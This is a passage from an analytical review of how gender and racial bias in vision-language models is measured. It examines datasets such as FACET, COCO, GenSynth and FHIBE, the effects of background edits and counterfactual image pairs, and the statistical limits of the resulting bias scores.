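This averages the model's behaviour over all surroundings b, weighted by how often people of that gender appear in them. If women and men appear in the same surroundings, p(b | g) is simply p(b), so a change that preserves the overall mix of surroundings will leave the score almost the same. If their surroundings differ, a change that disturbs the link between gender and surroundings will move the score. On this reasoning, a large shift in the score is a sign of a spurious correlation.

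The weak point is the assumption that the change leaves the overall mix intact. Small random hue shifts may come close to this, but blurring and masking do not. Blurring, for example, leaves no picture with a sharp background.

Suppose half the men and half the women in a test set are in offices and the rest are in kitchens, so setting and gender are uncorrelated. A model is asked whether each person could be an accountant. In offices its answer is "yes" for 60% of the men and 50% of the women, and in kitchens for 20% of both, so the overall gap is 5 points. When a blur hides the setting, its answer is "yes" for 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap is now 20 points, a relative change of 300%, even though the test set has no spurious correlation, because the visible kitchens had masked part of the model's gender bias.

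Something like this may have happened with CLIP. Blurring the background raised MaxSkew in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, test set and strength, though it should have lowered the scores if background cues were inflating them. A blurred background may make the person stand out, as in a portrait, so that gender counts for more. Masking objects lowered MaxSkew in 59 of 60 combinations, which fits with objects contributing to the measured bias. But the black patches might also make the ranking more random, which would lower the score whatever objects they covered. Δ ignores the direction of a change, so it does not show this difference between blurring and masking.

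Hirota and colleagues also checked whether the features that best predict gender cause the largest shifts. The correlation was 0.31 for chat models and 0.54 for CLIP variants, so the strength of a cue accounts for about 10% and 29% of the variation in the shifts. Even these figures may overstate the link, because the four kinds of change have no common scale. The strongest lighting change moves brightness by at most 12% of its range, while the weakest blur removes detail from the whole background, so lighting may have had little effect because the change was mild.

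Comparing the same change across test sets is fairer, but the results conflict on whether stronger cues lead to larger effects. PHASE has the strongest background cues, and a weak blur produced a median shift of 24% in CLIP variants there, compared with 10% to 13% on the other sets. PHASE also has the strongest object cues, but masking a tenth of the objects moved chat models' scores by a median of 4% there, compared with 19% to 23% on the other sets.

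A cleaner experiment would swap backgrounds between pictures of women and pictures of men. This would break the link between background and gender while keeping the overall mix of backgrounds the same, as the derivation requires.

### Rankings

People often use bias scores to choose between models, so a change in ranking could matter even when the scores change little. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the five chat models ranked to the second most biased when objects were masked. Its first place meant very little, because its original gap was 0.65 points and two other models had gaps of 0.68 and 0.72. Its later position is harder to dismiss, because masking 20% of the objects raised its gap to 1.20 points and lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 1.62 to 1.04, reversing a difference of almost a full point.

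The CLIP rankings changed less. On COCO-gender, all five models kept the same order under the weakest blur. Under stronger blurs, two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, but SigLIP remained the most biased at every blur strength.

### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test set without spurious correlations, because nobody can label and balance every feature of a photograph. They recommend publishing each bias score with its average Δ. In their example, a model with a yes-answer gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%.

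The example does not support this verdict. A 10% change would put the first model's gap between 0.045 and 0.055, and a 50% change would put the second model's between 0.015 and 0.045. The second model is less stable, but even its largest gap is no bigger than the first model's smallest.

They also suggest a combined score, in which α sets how much stability counts and Δ is written as a fraction:

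β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

With α = 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second still looks better. The first looks better only if α is greater than 2, and the paper does not recommend a value. Bias multiplied by Δ is the size of the shift, so β equals the original score plus α times the shift in points. This formula therefore avoids the problem with small original scores, but testers could get the same benefit by reporting the shift in percentage points, with its sign.

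To act on the proposal, a tester needs software that outlines people and detects objects, and has to run the test 13 times, once on the original pictures and once for each of the twelve changes. This is practical for a few thousand pictures. Getting testers to agree on the changes would be harder. Different blurs will give different sensitivities, so the figures are comparable only if everyone uses the same changes at the same strengths. Each shift also needs a confidence interval. A high sensitivity is a reason not to trust a score, but it doesn't provide a corrected one.

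### The four sets in 2026

Researchers still use most of these sets. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) reports MaxSkew on FACET, one of the combinations that proved sensitive to masked objects. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses 25,416 FACET pictures and finds significant gender gaps in 19 of 42 classes, mostly occupations. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), *ViD* (2026) and *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* all use both FACET and COCO. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) uses PHASE, and includes pictures of sport and caring because people associate sport with men and caring with women. None of these studies uses MIAP.

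*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* warns against judging a model on a single dataset, because three of its six captioning models reversed the direction of their bias between COCO and a smaller set. The advice is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. All three models had a gap of 0.84 points on the smaller set, which is a difference of one picture out of the 119 for each gender.

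There is little sign that researchers have adopted sensitivity reporting. *ViD* gives a p-value and a 95% confidence interval, but these account only for chance, not for surroundings. Even Hirota, the proposal's lead author, has taken a different approach. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) replaced the four sets with FairFace, a collection of face pictures with little background. They checked the influence of surroundings on only one model, by comparing the vocabulary of its answers for FairFace and COCO pictures, and did not measure how much its bias score changed.

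They had another reason to abandon the yes-answer test. In a sample of 300 of its prompts, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98%. For three open models, the rate was between 71% and 90%. These rates count "unsure" as a refusal, although the test offers it as an answer and it is arguably the right one. A model that almost always answers "unsure" will have a yes-answer gap close to zero, where Δ is unreliable.

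Hirota, Boone and colleagues instead presented each picture as a photo of the user and set an unrelated task, such as writing a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and all 20 wrote different stories for women and men, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean larger differences, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0. These scores partly reflect chance, because the published formula gives 100 to any job that appears in only one story.

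Other researchers generate or edit the pictures themselves. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of workers whose gender is not visible. Changing the clothing from blue to pink substantially weakened the models' internal association with men, so colour can matter more than tests with small hue shifts suggest. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes the opposite approach of changing only the face in a real photograph. Five models still treated the groups differently, which is better evidence of a direct effect than any score on the four sets.

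## Edited and generated pictures

A tester can also make the missing pictures. Editing software can turn a photograph of a man skateboarding into one of a woman skateboarding on the same ramp in the same light. The two pictures form a counterfactual pair, meaning that ideally they differ only in the attribute being tested. A set of such pairs has equal numbers of men and women in every setting, so the surroundings alone cannot make the test results differ by gender.

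Pairs also make a test more precise, because both versions of a scene are about equally difficult for the model. Write D for the share of pairs in which the model gets one version right and the other wrong, g for the gap in accuracy and n for the number of pairs. The standard error of the gap is then

SE = √( (D − g²) / n )

If D is 20%, about 150 pairs are enough to detect a true gap of 10 points four times out of five. A test with unpaired pictures would need about 390 per group. Both advantages depend on the software changing only what the tester asks.

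### How GenSynth edits COCO

Smith and colleagues built a set of pairs called GenSynth from COCO's 2017 training pictures. They started with the 11,541 pictures that show one person and have a gender label derived from their captions. They cropped each picture to the rectangle around the person and gave the crop to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. Editing the whole picture had given worse results, with invented details.

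They used four instructions for each gender, such as "Turn this person into a woman", each at two strengths. This produced eight male and eight female versions of each person, which they pasted back into the original scene. Both pictures in a pair are therefore edited, whatever the original showed. If only the women had been edited, a model that reacted to traces of editing would have seemed to react to gender.

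Many of the edits looked artificial or failed to change the person's gender. To remove these, Smith and colleagues converted all the real and edited crops into CLIP embeddings and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each edit. An edit passed if at least five neighbours were real photographs and at least 26 showed the intended gender. They kept a scene if at least one male and one female version passed, then chose one of each at random. This left 3,973 scenes (34%) and 7,946 pictures.

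CLIP recognised the intended gender in 83.9% of the unfiltered edits and 95.5% of the final ones, compared with 93.6% of the original photographs. This check is partly circular, since CLIP's embeddings were also used to filter the edits. The filter may also favour people who look especially typical of their gender. Smith and colleagues warn that the editing model may add pink clothes to women and beards to men. They tried the words "masculine" and "feminine" to avoid a strict division into men and women, but the results were often unusable.

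### What happened to the scores

Smith and colleagues compared five versions of CLIP on the original photographs and the edited pairs. CLIP-clip omits the parts of the embedding most closely tied to gender, and DebiasCLIP had extra training to reduce bias. The two OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION datasets of different sizes.

| Model | MaxSkew@25, originals | MaxSkew@25, edited | MaxSkew@100, originals | MaxSkew@100, edited |
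|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

At K = 25, the range across models shrank from 0.06 to 0.02. Smith and colleagues infer that measured gender bias may largely come from surroundings and other spurious correlations rather than gender itself.

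The drop in the scores is too small to support the word "largely". CLIP scored 0.26 on the gender-balanced originals and 0.23 on the edited pairs, which correspond to about 65% and 63% of the top 25 pictures showing the same gender. A random ranker would score about 0.14, so roughly three-quarters of CLIP's excess over chance remained after the editing equalised the surroundings. A ranker that ignored the person would score lower than a random one, about 0.04, because it would place both versions of a scene next to each other. The remaining skew must therefore come from inside the edited rectangle, either from gender or from something else that the editing changed.

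The range may also be narrower because editing blurs the differences between models. CLIP-clip has less information about gender than the other models, yet it scored almost the same on the edited pairs. This fits Smith and colleagues' reading if CLIP-clip had mainly lost its links between gender and surroundings, but it could also happen if all five models were reacting to flaws in the edits. Most of the original photographs show men, so the male versions probably needed less alteration on average and may look more natural.

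A tester could check this by separating scenes that originally showed men from those that showed women. A model that ranks the less altered version higher would favour men in the first group and women in the second. Smith and colleagues do not report this comparison, and MaxSkew does not show which gender a model favours.

The score also depends on the filter. Comparing the edits with a different image model, DINO, left only 571 scenes, and CLIP's MaxSkew@25 fell to 0.15. That drop of 0.08 is twice the drop from the originals to GenSynth. Part of it may come from the smaller pool, in which the top 25 more often includes both versions of a scene. Either way, scores from different edited sets are not comparable.

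Editing can add pictures of some groups that are scarce in COCO. If a third of the 2021 audit's 1,096 pictures of darker-skinned people passed the filter, they would supply about 370 pictures of darker-skinned women, instead of 226, and as many of darker-skinned men, provided that each picture shows one person and the edits preserve skin tone. But editing the person cannot add the hospital wards and courtrooms that COCO lacks, and Smith and colleagues note that their filter tends to favour simple scenes.

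### Crossing race, gender and occupation

Generating the whole picture avoids relying on existing scenes. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of people in 260 occupations. Each caption, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", combined two attributes from six races, two genders and five physical characteristics.

Changing a word or two in a caption normally produces a quite different picture. Howard and colleagues limited this with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and at each step it links the caption's words to regions of the picture. Prompt-to-Prompt uses the same links for several captions, which keeps the layout similar, so twelve captions can produce twelve different people in much the same pose and place. Sharing the links too much prevents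 larger changes, but sharing them too little lets the scene change, so Howard and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each group of captions.

This process produced 5.4 million pictures, of which 170,832, or about 3%, remained after filtering. The filters removed poor matches to the captions, unsafe content and sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes. In a sample of race-and-gender sets, 97.5% of the pictures that passed matched their captions. The final dataset includes 7,936 complete race-and-gender sets, each with one picture of a Black woman. COCO has far fewer pictures of Black women, although the people in the generated pictures are not real.

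Howard and colleagues' bias scores are harder to interpret. For each occupation, they took the top 12 pictures for a neutral phrase and calculated MaxSkew across the 12 combinations of race and gender. CLIP averaged 1.02 on a fifth of the occupations. They compare this with CLIP's score of 0.27 on VisoGender and conclude that their dataset reveals much more skew.

However, 12 random pictures from 12 equally large groups rarely include one from each. The most common group usually has two or three, and the average MaxSkew is also about 1.02, so CLIP's score is no higher than chance would produce. Another model, ALIP, scored 1.40. CLIP may still be biased, because a model that responded only to the scene would tend to rank all 12 versions of it together and score well below chance. CLIP's top 12 pictures of doctors included no Black women, but a random top 12 would leave out any given group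 about 35% of the time. A score based on the top 120 would be much more informative.

For *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of male and female workers, then edited them with InstructPix2Pix to change each worker's gender. Filtering left 5,924 pairs of pictures covering 177 occupations. They asked chat models to choose between two similar occupations, one mostly male in US statistics and one mostly female, such as pilot and flight attendant. The score measures how much changing the worker's gender shifts the probability that the model assigns to the correct occupation.

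Only one picture in each of these pairs is edited, but the scoring partly corrects for this. Suppose that being a man raises the probability of "pilot" by g and that editing a picture lowers it by e. The probability is then higher for the man's picture by g + e in pairs that start with a man, and by g − e in pairs that start with a woman. The average is g, so the effect of editing cancels out, but only if editing lowers the probability by the same amount in both directions.

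Across 15 open models, the average shift was about 3 percentage points. The largest shift for any one model was 37 points, for dentist and dental hygienist. Xiao and colleagues report that more accurate models were more biased, but some of the least accurate ones hardly used the pictures, so they could not show much bias in response to them. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy changed by about 96 points when the two answers swapped places, so it must have been choosing mainly by position.

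Xiao and colleagues varied only gender. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) covered 167 identities, including nationalities, religions and disabilities. They generated about 12,000 pictures for each gender and placed people side by side to make more than 30 million combinations. Each person appears in about 2,500 combinations on average, so one stereotyped picture can affect thousands of test items. Human reviewers checked a 10% sample. The software generated each person separately, so the surroundings can also differ between groups, as they do in photographs.

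Editing only the face of a real photograph gives much tighter control. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* starts with 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations, and uses an editing model to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated people's salaries, its estimates varied less between groups on these pictures than on a set of ordinary photographs. When it estimated their education, the variation was smaller for four of the seven groups and larger for the other three.

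This supports the view that surroundings contribute to measured bias, although the two sets also differ in other ways. Even with identical surroundings, models often favoured white men and disfavoured Black women when they had to pick the higher earner from two versions of a photograph. Results for individual occupations are less certain because each has only eight scenes.

### What editing models change unasked

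Editing can introduce new differences between groups, which is another reason to doubt, as Hirota and colleagues do, that anyone can build a test set free of such cues. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six models instructions to change hair, accessories or pose in pictures of celebrities. Across about a million pictures, the models made roughly 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as changing someone's hair colour along with the hairstyle.

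Most of the models carried out the requested edits about equally well for women and men and for lighter and darker skin. But they made more unrequested changes to men, especially darker-skinned men, and to older people. Part of the gender difference may arise because the count includes beards and moustaches, which give men's faces more features that can change. Even so, in a bias test, pairs made from darker-skinned men would be less well matched than others.

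Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested whether three editing models changed people's race, skin tone or gender when the instructions didn't mention these attributes. Each model edited each of 84 portraits with each of 20 instructions, such as presenting the person as a senior executive. Two vision-language models judged the 5,040 results and rated the skin as lighter than in the original in 62% to 71% of them, depending on the editing model. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. Apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of the pictures of white people.

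Human raters also saw differences between racial groups, but they saw much less lightening than the vision-language models did. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the human averages for the three editing models were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the vision-language models' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. These results support the direction of the effect better than its size. The sample was also small, with only 12 portraits per racial group.

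Even a modest shift matters for sets that cross race with gender. If changing a Black man into a woman also lightens the skin, the pair differs in two attributes, and either could explain a difference in a model's responses. GenSynth's published checks cover gender and how well the pictures match their captions, but not skin tone. Seo and colleagues reduced unwanted changes of race by adding a description of the person's skin, face and hair to each instruction, but this also made the edits weaker.

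Human checking can remove bad pairs, but it may leave few pairs to use. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, kept only 230 of 720 edited pairs from one set of face pictures and 144 of 632 from another. InstructPix2Pix also tended to remove make-up when it changed a woman into a man. Jung and colleagues told their annotators to accept this, because rejecting every such pair would have removed many more pictures. Some of their pairs therefore differ in make-up as well as sex.

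### Why the instructions must name the group

Generating pictures from neutral captions leads to the same shortage as searching the web with neutral queries. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) asked the image generator Midjourney for one picture of each of 67 occupations without specifying gender. The pictures showed 55 men, 11 women and one person whose gender was unclear. The women included a nurse, a florist, a flight attendant and a cheerleader.

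One picture per occupation is too few to show how often Midjourney would draw a woman doctor, but the overall imbalance is far too large to be due to chance. Such an imbalance would make neutral captions a very inefficient way to fill a balanced test's cells. If a generator draws women in 5% of its pictures of a role, a tester needs 100 pictures on average to get five women.

Describing the role instead of naming it raised the number of women from 11 to 22. However, one of the descriptions used for "doctor" was "someone who helps people in hospital", which could equally mean a nurse. Some of the increase may therefore come from Midjourney drawing different jobs.

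For their released dataset, Kamali and colleagues named the gender in every prompt and obtained one woman and one man for each of 64 occupations. The numbers are equal, but the scenes can differ because Midjourney drew each picture separately. Using an editing model to change the occupation in an existing picture can also change the person's gender. In a supplementary experiment by Seo and colleagues, two editing models shifted people towards the stereotypical gender for an occupation in 84% and 86% of cases. A tester who wants a picture of a female mechanic should therefore specify both the gender and the occupation, and check both in the result.

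### What matched pairs cannot detect

A model can give the same answer for both pictures in every edited pair and still treat women and men differently in real photographs. Jung and colleagues showed this with classifiers that recognise blond hair. An ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.3% of the edited pairs. Training it to give both versions the same answer reduced this to 2.5%, but on real photographs the largest gap between women and men with the same true hair colour rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

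Jung and colleagues attribute this to features, such as hair length, that correlate with sex but that the edit doesn't change. Both pictures in a pair show hair of the same length, so a classifier can rely on hair length and still give the same answer for both. In real photographs, women have long hair more often than men, so relying on hair length produces a gap between the sexes.

Surroundings can have the same effect, because both pictures in a pair share them too. Edited pairs are the better test of whether a model responds to a person's apparent gender. To find out whether women get worse results in practice, a tester also needs unedited photographs from the setting where people will use the model.

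## Pictures collected or chosen for the purpose

Two companies have built collections of unedited photographs specifically for bias testing. Meta searched a large licensed collection for people in chosen occupations and activities. Sony AI paid people to send in photographs of themselves.

### FACET: choosing by occupation

Meta's collection, FACET, has 31,702 pictures with labels for 49,551 people, each in at least one of 52 classes. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (*FACET*, 2023) chose the classes from a list of 1,239 words for kinds of people. They kept only those with at least 500 pictures in ImageNet-21k, a widely used set of labelled pictures, so that models trained on it could be tested without further training. They also concentrated on work, sport, art and leisure. The final list includes doctors, nurses, electricians, skateboarders and backpackers.

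Software then searched the captions and tags of about six million photographs for words related to each class. Trained annotators looked at the candidates and rejected about 80% of them. Gustafson and colleagues did not use an image-recognition model to shortlist pictures, because its biases could have shaped the selection.

Annotators drew a rectangle around each matching person and chose a class, plus a second class if the first was uncertain. Three annotators then rated the person's skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale, each choosing at least two neighbouring steps. If any of the three disagreed with the class or the rectangle, the picture went back for relabelling. Annotators also recorded perceived gender, age group, hair, lighting and how much of the person was visible.

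When a class had too few examples, Gustafson and colleagues drew more candidates for it. They describe no such step for gender or skin tone. In their dataset, about 67% of the people look like men and 21% like women, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. The ratio in COCO, which was not designed for bias tests, is 2 to 1.

| Class | People | Men | Women | Darkest skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 861 | 361 | 313 | 6 |
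| Nurse | 1,124 | 322 | 535 | 6 |
| Hairdresser | 461 | 342 | 85 | 17 |
| Repairman | 1,430 | 1,187 | 54 | 18 |
| Electrician | 505 | 415 | 7 | 9 |
| Carpenter | 268 | 230 | 7 | 9 |

In FACET, Gustafson and colleagues compare women and men in a class only if there are at least 50 pictures of each, which rules out electricians and carpenters. At least a dozen of the 52 classes have fewer than 50 women. Like VisoGender, FACET therefore provides the least evidence about the occupations in which women are rarest. At the proportion of women found among FACET's electricians, a tester would have to look at pictures of about 6,000 electricians to find 100 women.

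### Women and men as doctors in FACET

FACET includes 361 men and 313 women labelled as doctors, far more than VisoGender, which has fifteen pictures of each. With FACET's numbers and accuracy near one half, a gap between men and women of more than about 8 points would be unlikely to come from chance. But Gustafson and colleagues test classification only on pictures with one labelled person, and these contain about 42% of the people in the dataset. If the same share holds for doctors, the threshold rises to about 12 points.

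In the test, CLIP had to pick the right class for each person. It recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when they were women. Doctors are not among the ten classes with the largest gaps in either direction, so CLIP's gap for doctors was at most 1.4 points in favour of men or 4.5 in favour of women. But with so few pictures, the true gap could be several points larger. The gap for nurses is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but with dozens of classes to compare, one or two gaps of that size could still be due to chance.

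The second class may also hide some of the bias a tester is looking for. Gustafson and colleagues give the example of a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. If an annotator chose both classes, either answer counts as correct, so a model that called every such man a doctor and every such woman a nurse would get full marks. If an annotator chose only one class, the choice may reflect a stereotype, as it may in VisoGender.

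About 22% of the doctors have no gender label, twice the rate for the whole set, probably because many of the pictures date from the Covid-19 pandemic and show doctors in masks and protective clothing. The doctors left for a gender comparison are therefore easier to see than doctors in general.

It is harder to tell whether the settings are comparable, because FACET labels lighting but not place. Hirota and colleagues found that bias scores on FACET shift when objects or backgrounds change. A tester could match the pictures by their surroundings. If 40% of the pictures of women had a close match, as in the COCO audit, about 125 pictures of women and 125 of men would remain, enough to detect a large bias in the results for doctors.

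Sorting the doctors by skin tone as well leaves far fewer pictures to compare. At least one annotator placed six of the doctors at the darkest step, and between 69 and 96 at one of the three darkest. If the share of women in this larger group is the same as among all the doctors, it includes about 25 to 35 women. Comparing two groups of 30 would miss gaps of up to about 25 percentage points.

### FHIBE: paying people for their own photographs

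The people in FACET's pictures did not agree to take part in a bias test, but the 1,981 people in Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) did. FHIBE has 10,318 pictures of them, taken in 81 countries and areas. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was made.

Sony hired data vendors, companies that recruit and pay people for small online jobs. Participants had to be adults, pass a short English test and sign a consent form. The invitation warned that others might misuse the published pictures, for example to make deepfakes (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Each person could send up to ten photographs, including old ones, preferably taken on different days. Photographs taken close together in time had to show different clothes and places. A second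 person could appear if they also signed a consent form. Sony used an image generator to paint over anyone else in the background.

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people in the pictures was twelve times the minimum wage.

Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone and hair type, as well as what they were doing and where, so nobody had to guess their gender or origins from a photograph. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people tend to treat pronouns as more public. Self-reporting does not remove disagreement about skin tone, though. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares the labels with those of Sony's own checkers. For apparent skin tone, average agreement was 0.53 for one vendor and 0.48 for another, where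 1 is perfect agreement.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony promises to handle each request within 30 days and, where possible, to replace the picture with one of a person with similar pronouns, age and ancestry. It then tells everyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. As the consent form states, withdrawal can't undo research that others have already published.

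### Rejected pictures and the final bill

The vendors delivered 28,703 pictures, of which Sony released about 36%. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking its rules, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person in them. Hutiri and Hoag also mention random removal of pictures from over-represented groups, which may account for most of the other unreleased pictures.

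The suspected fraud matters because consent isn't valid if the wrong person signed the form. Reverse image search helped, but 62% of its matches were false alarms, and it missed pictures behind logins. Xiang and colleagues therefore searched by hand for pictures of 400 people chosen at random from the 2,017 remaining. They found 14 of these people (3.5%) online and removed them.

At that rate, the same search would have found about 57 of the 1,617 people they did not check. Some of those 57 may have sent in photographs they had also posted elsewhere, so the number who never consented could be lower. It could be higher, because a search cannot find every stolen picture.

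Xiang and colleagues suggest that paying people well may have encouraged fraud. Vendors offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to impersonate them. The rejected pictures were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Removing these pictures made some of the smallest groups even smaller.

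The pictures cost about $308,500, or $10.75 per picture delivered and $30 per picture released. Checking, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to $74 per released picture. That total leaves out the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who worked at least part-time on a project that took two to three years. Xiang and colleagues compare this with GeoDE, a collection of pictures of objects, which cost $1.08 per picture.

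A test with 390 women doctors and 390 men doctors would need 780 pictures, which would cost about $23,000 at $30 each. Twenty occupations would need 15,600 pictures and cost about $470,000. These rough estimates exclude fixed costs, and the real price would probably be higher because doctors are harder to recruit than the general public and a tester would want a different person in each picture.

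### Is FHIBE balanced?

Hutiri and Hoag call FHIBE "demographically balanced", but later in the same document they acknowledge that it is not. Sony had asked for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, and the vendors could not deliver them. The supplement gives the number of times people from each group appear:

| Attribute | Larger group | Smaller group | Ratio |
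|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | He: 5,825 | She: 5,037 | 1.2 |
| Skin tone (Fitzpatrick) | Step 6: 3,151 | Step 1: 533 | 5.9 |
| Age | 18 to 29: 6,057 | 60 and over: 484 | 12.5 |
| Ancestry | Africa: 5,249 | Oceania: 96 | 55 |

Of the attributes in the table, FHIBE is therefore close to balanced only on pronouns. The 50 groups presumably combine two sets of pronouns, five age bands and five regions of ancestry. If so, the 96 appearances of people with ancestry in Oceania are split among ten groups, and the smallest can have at most nine. A set balanced across all 50 groups could then have at most 450 single-person pictures. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* calls the dataset "globally diverse", which is more accurate than "balanced".

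In FHIBE, people with darker skin (steps 4 to 6) appear 7,049 times and people with lighter skin 3,892 times, the reverse of the imbalance in COCO. If women make up the same share of both groups, darker-skinned women appear about 3,200 times, compared with 226 pictures in the COCO audit. FHIBE has plenty of pictures for a test that needs only gender and two skin-tone groups.

Dividing the pictures into finer groups soon leaves few in many of them. Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, skin tone and detailed ancestry. Half of these combinations have nine pictures or fewer, and because one person can send ten, all the pictures in such a group could be from the same person.

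### What FHIBE has shown about models

Some of FHIBE's results depend on labels that older datasets lack. One test used software that divides a photograph of a face into parts such as the nose, hair and lips. On CelebAMask-HQ, an older set of celebrity faces whose only age labels are "young" and "not young", the software scored 0.84 and 0.83 out of 1. On FHIBE, it scored 0.83 for people aged 18 to 29 and 0.79 for people aged 60 and over. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to grey and white beards, a specific problem that developers can work on. The oldest group has only 358 pictures in this test.

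Xiang and colleagues also had CLIP choose between gendered and gender-neutral descriptions of each picture. It chose a neutral one for 69% of the people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". They infer that CLIP treats men as the default. The captions such models learn from may be one cause, since Seshadri and colleagues found that captions mention gender far more often for female mechanics than for male ones.

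Another experiment is stronger because it compares each picture with an altered copy of itself. When Xiang and colleagues blacked out the person, CLIP got better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. The person's presence had apparently made CLIP more likely to label a scene as outdoors, and the effect was larger for people of African ancestry. CLIP also labelled more pictures of people with African or Asian ancestry as rural. This is weaker evidence of bias, because more of those photographs may have been taken in the countryside.

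The chat-style model BLIP-2 used the wrong pronouns about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". It sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief" when asked about people's occupations. When the question implied that the person had committed a crime, it gave more toxic answers about people with darker skin and about those of African or Asian ancestry.

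CLIP and BLIP-2 are old models, but *FairLens* (2026) suggests that one underlying problem remains. It tested vision-language models with questions about hiring, law and healthcare, paired with photographs of real faces. The models frequently drew conclusions that a face cannot support, when they should have declined to answer.

Few outsiders seem to have used FHIBE so far. *Fingerprint² Bench* (2025), an anonymous hackathon entry, used 3,000 FHIBE pictures to test five small models on topics such as occupation and trust. Africa was the worst-treated of six regions in 14 of 25 comparisons, but the project's web page gives too little detail to support firm conclusions. FACET has been used more, including in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, an audit of chat-style models by Wu, Wang and colleagues.

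Bias tests on FACET and FHIBE can also give opposite results. Xiang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a program that finds people in pictures, on both. It scored higher for the lightest skin tone than the darkest on FACET (0.81 against 0.79), but lower on FHIBE (0.88 against 0.92). A developer with only one of these datasets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which skin tone the program did better on in the other.

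FHIBE's labels helped explain its conflicting result. The program did better when more of the body was visible. Among pictures that showed most of the body, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in its performance between skin tones. The gap on FHIBE therefore seems to depend on how people posed and what was in front of them, so collecting photographs for the purpose did not remove differences of that kind.

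### Could FHIBE show a doctor?

FHIBE has no label for occupation. Its closest labels are an indoor scene type called "workplace" and activities such as cooking or using an electronic device. Some participants may be doctors, but a tester could identify them only by guessing from their clothes. A tester therefore cannot use FHIBE to compare pictures of female and male doctors.

A tester can compare BLIP-2's answers about occupation across groups, but can't say which are correct. Participants also chose their own photographs, so some of the differences could come from the clothes and places shown.

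Xiang and colleagues at Sony wanted natural photographs, so they accepted old ones and did not ask participants to pose as doctors. Staged pictures of two actors in the same white coat and consulting room would be as well matched as an edited pair, without the editing flaws, but they would share the weaknesses of stock photographs.

A comparison by Xiang and colleagues gives an idea of how much a fixed setting can reduce the variety of pictures in a dataset. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is higher when the pictures in a set differ more from one another. FACET scored 93.5, COCO 86.2 and FHIBE 69.6. Two earlier sets of consenting people, filmed mostly indoors and facing the camera, scored 28.7 and 41.9.

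Less varied pictures are often also easier for models. DETR, another program that finds people, scored 0.94 to 0.97 for every skin tone on FHIBE and 0.81 to 0.83 on FACET. Scores as high as those on FHIBE leave little room for a gap between groups to appear.

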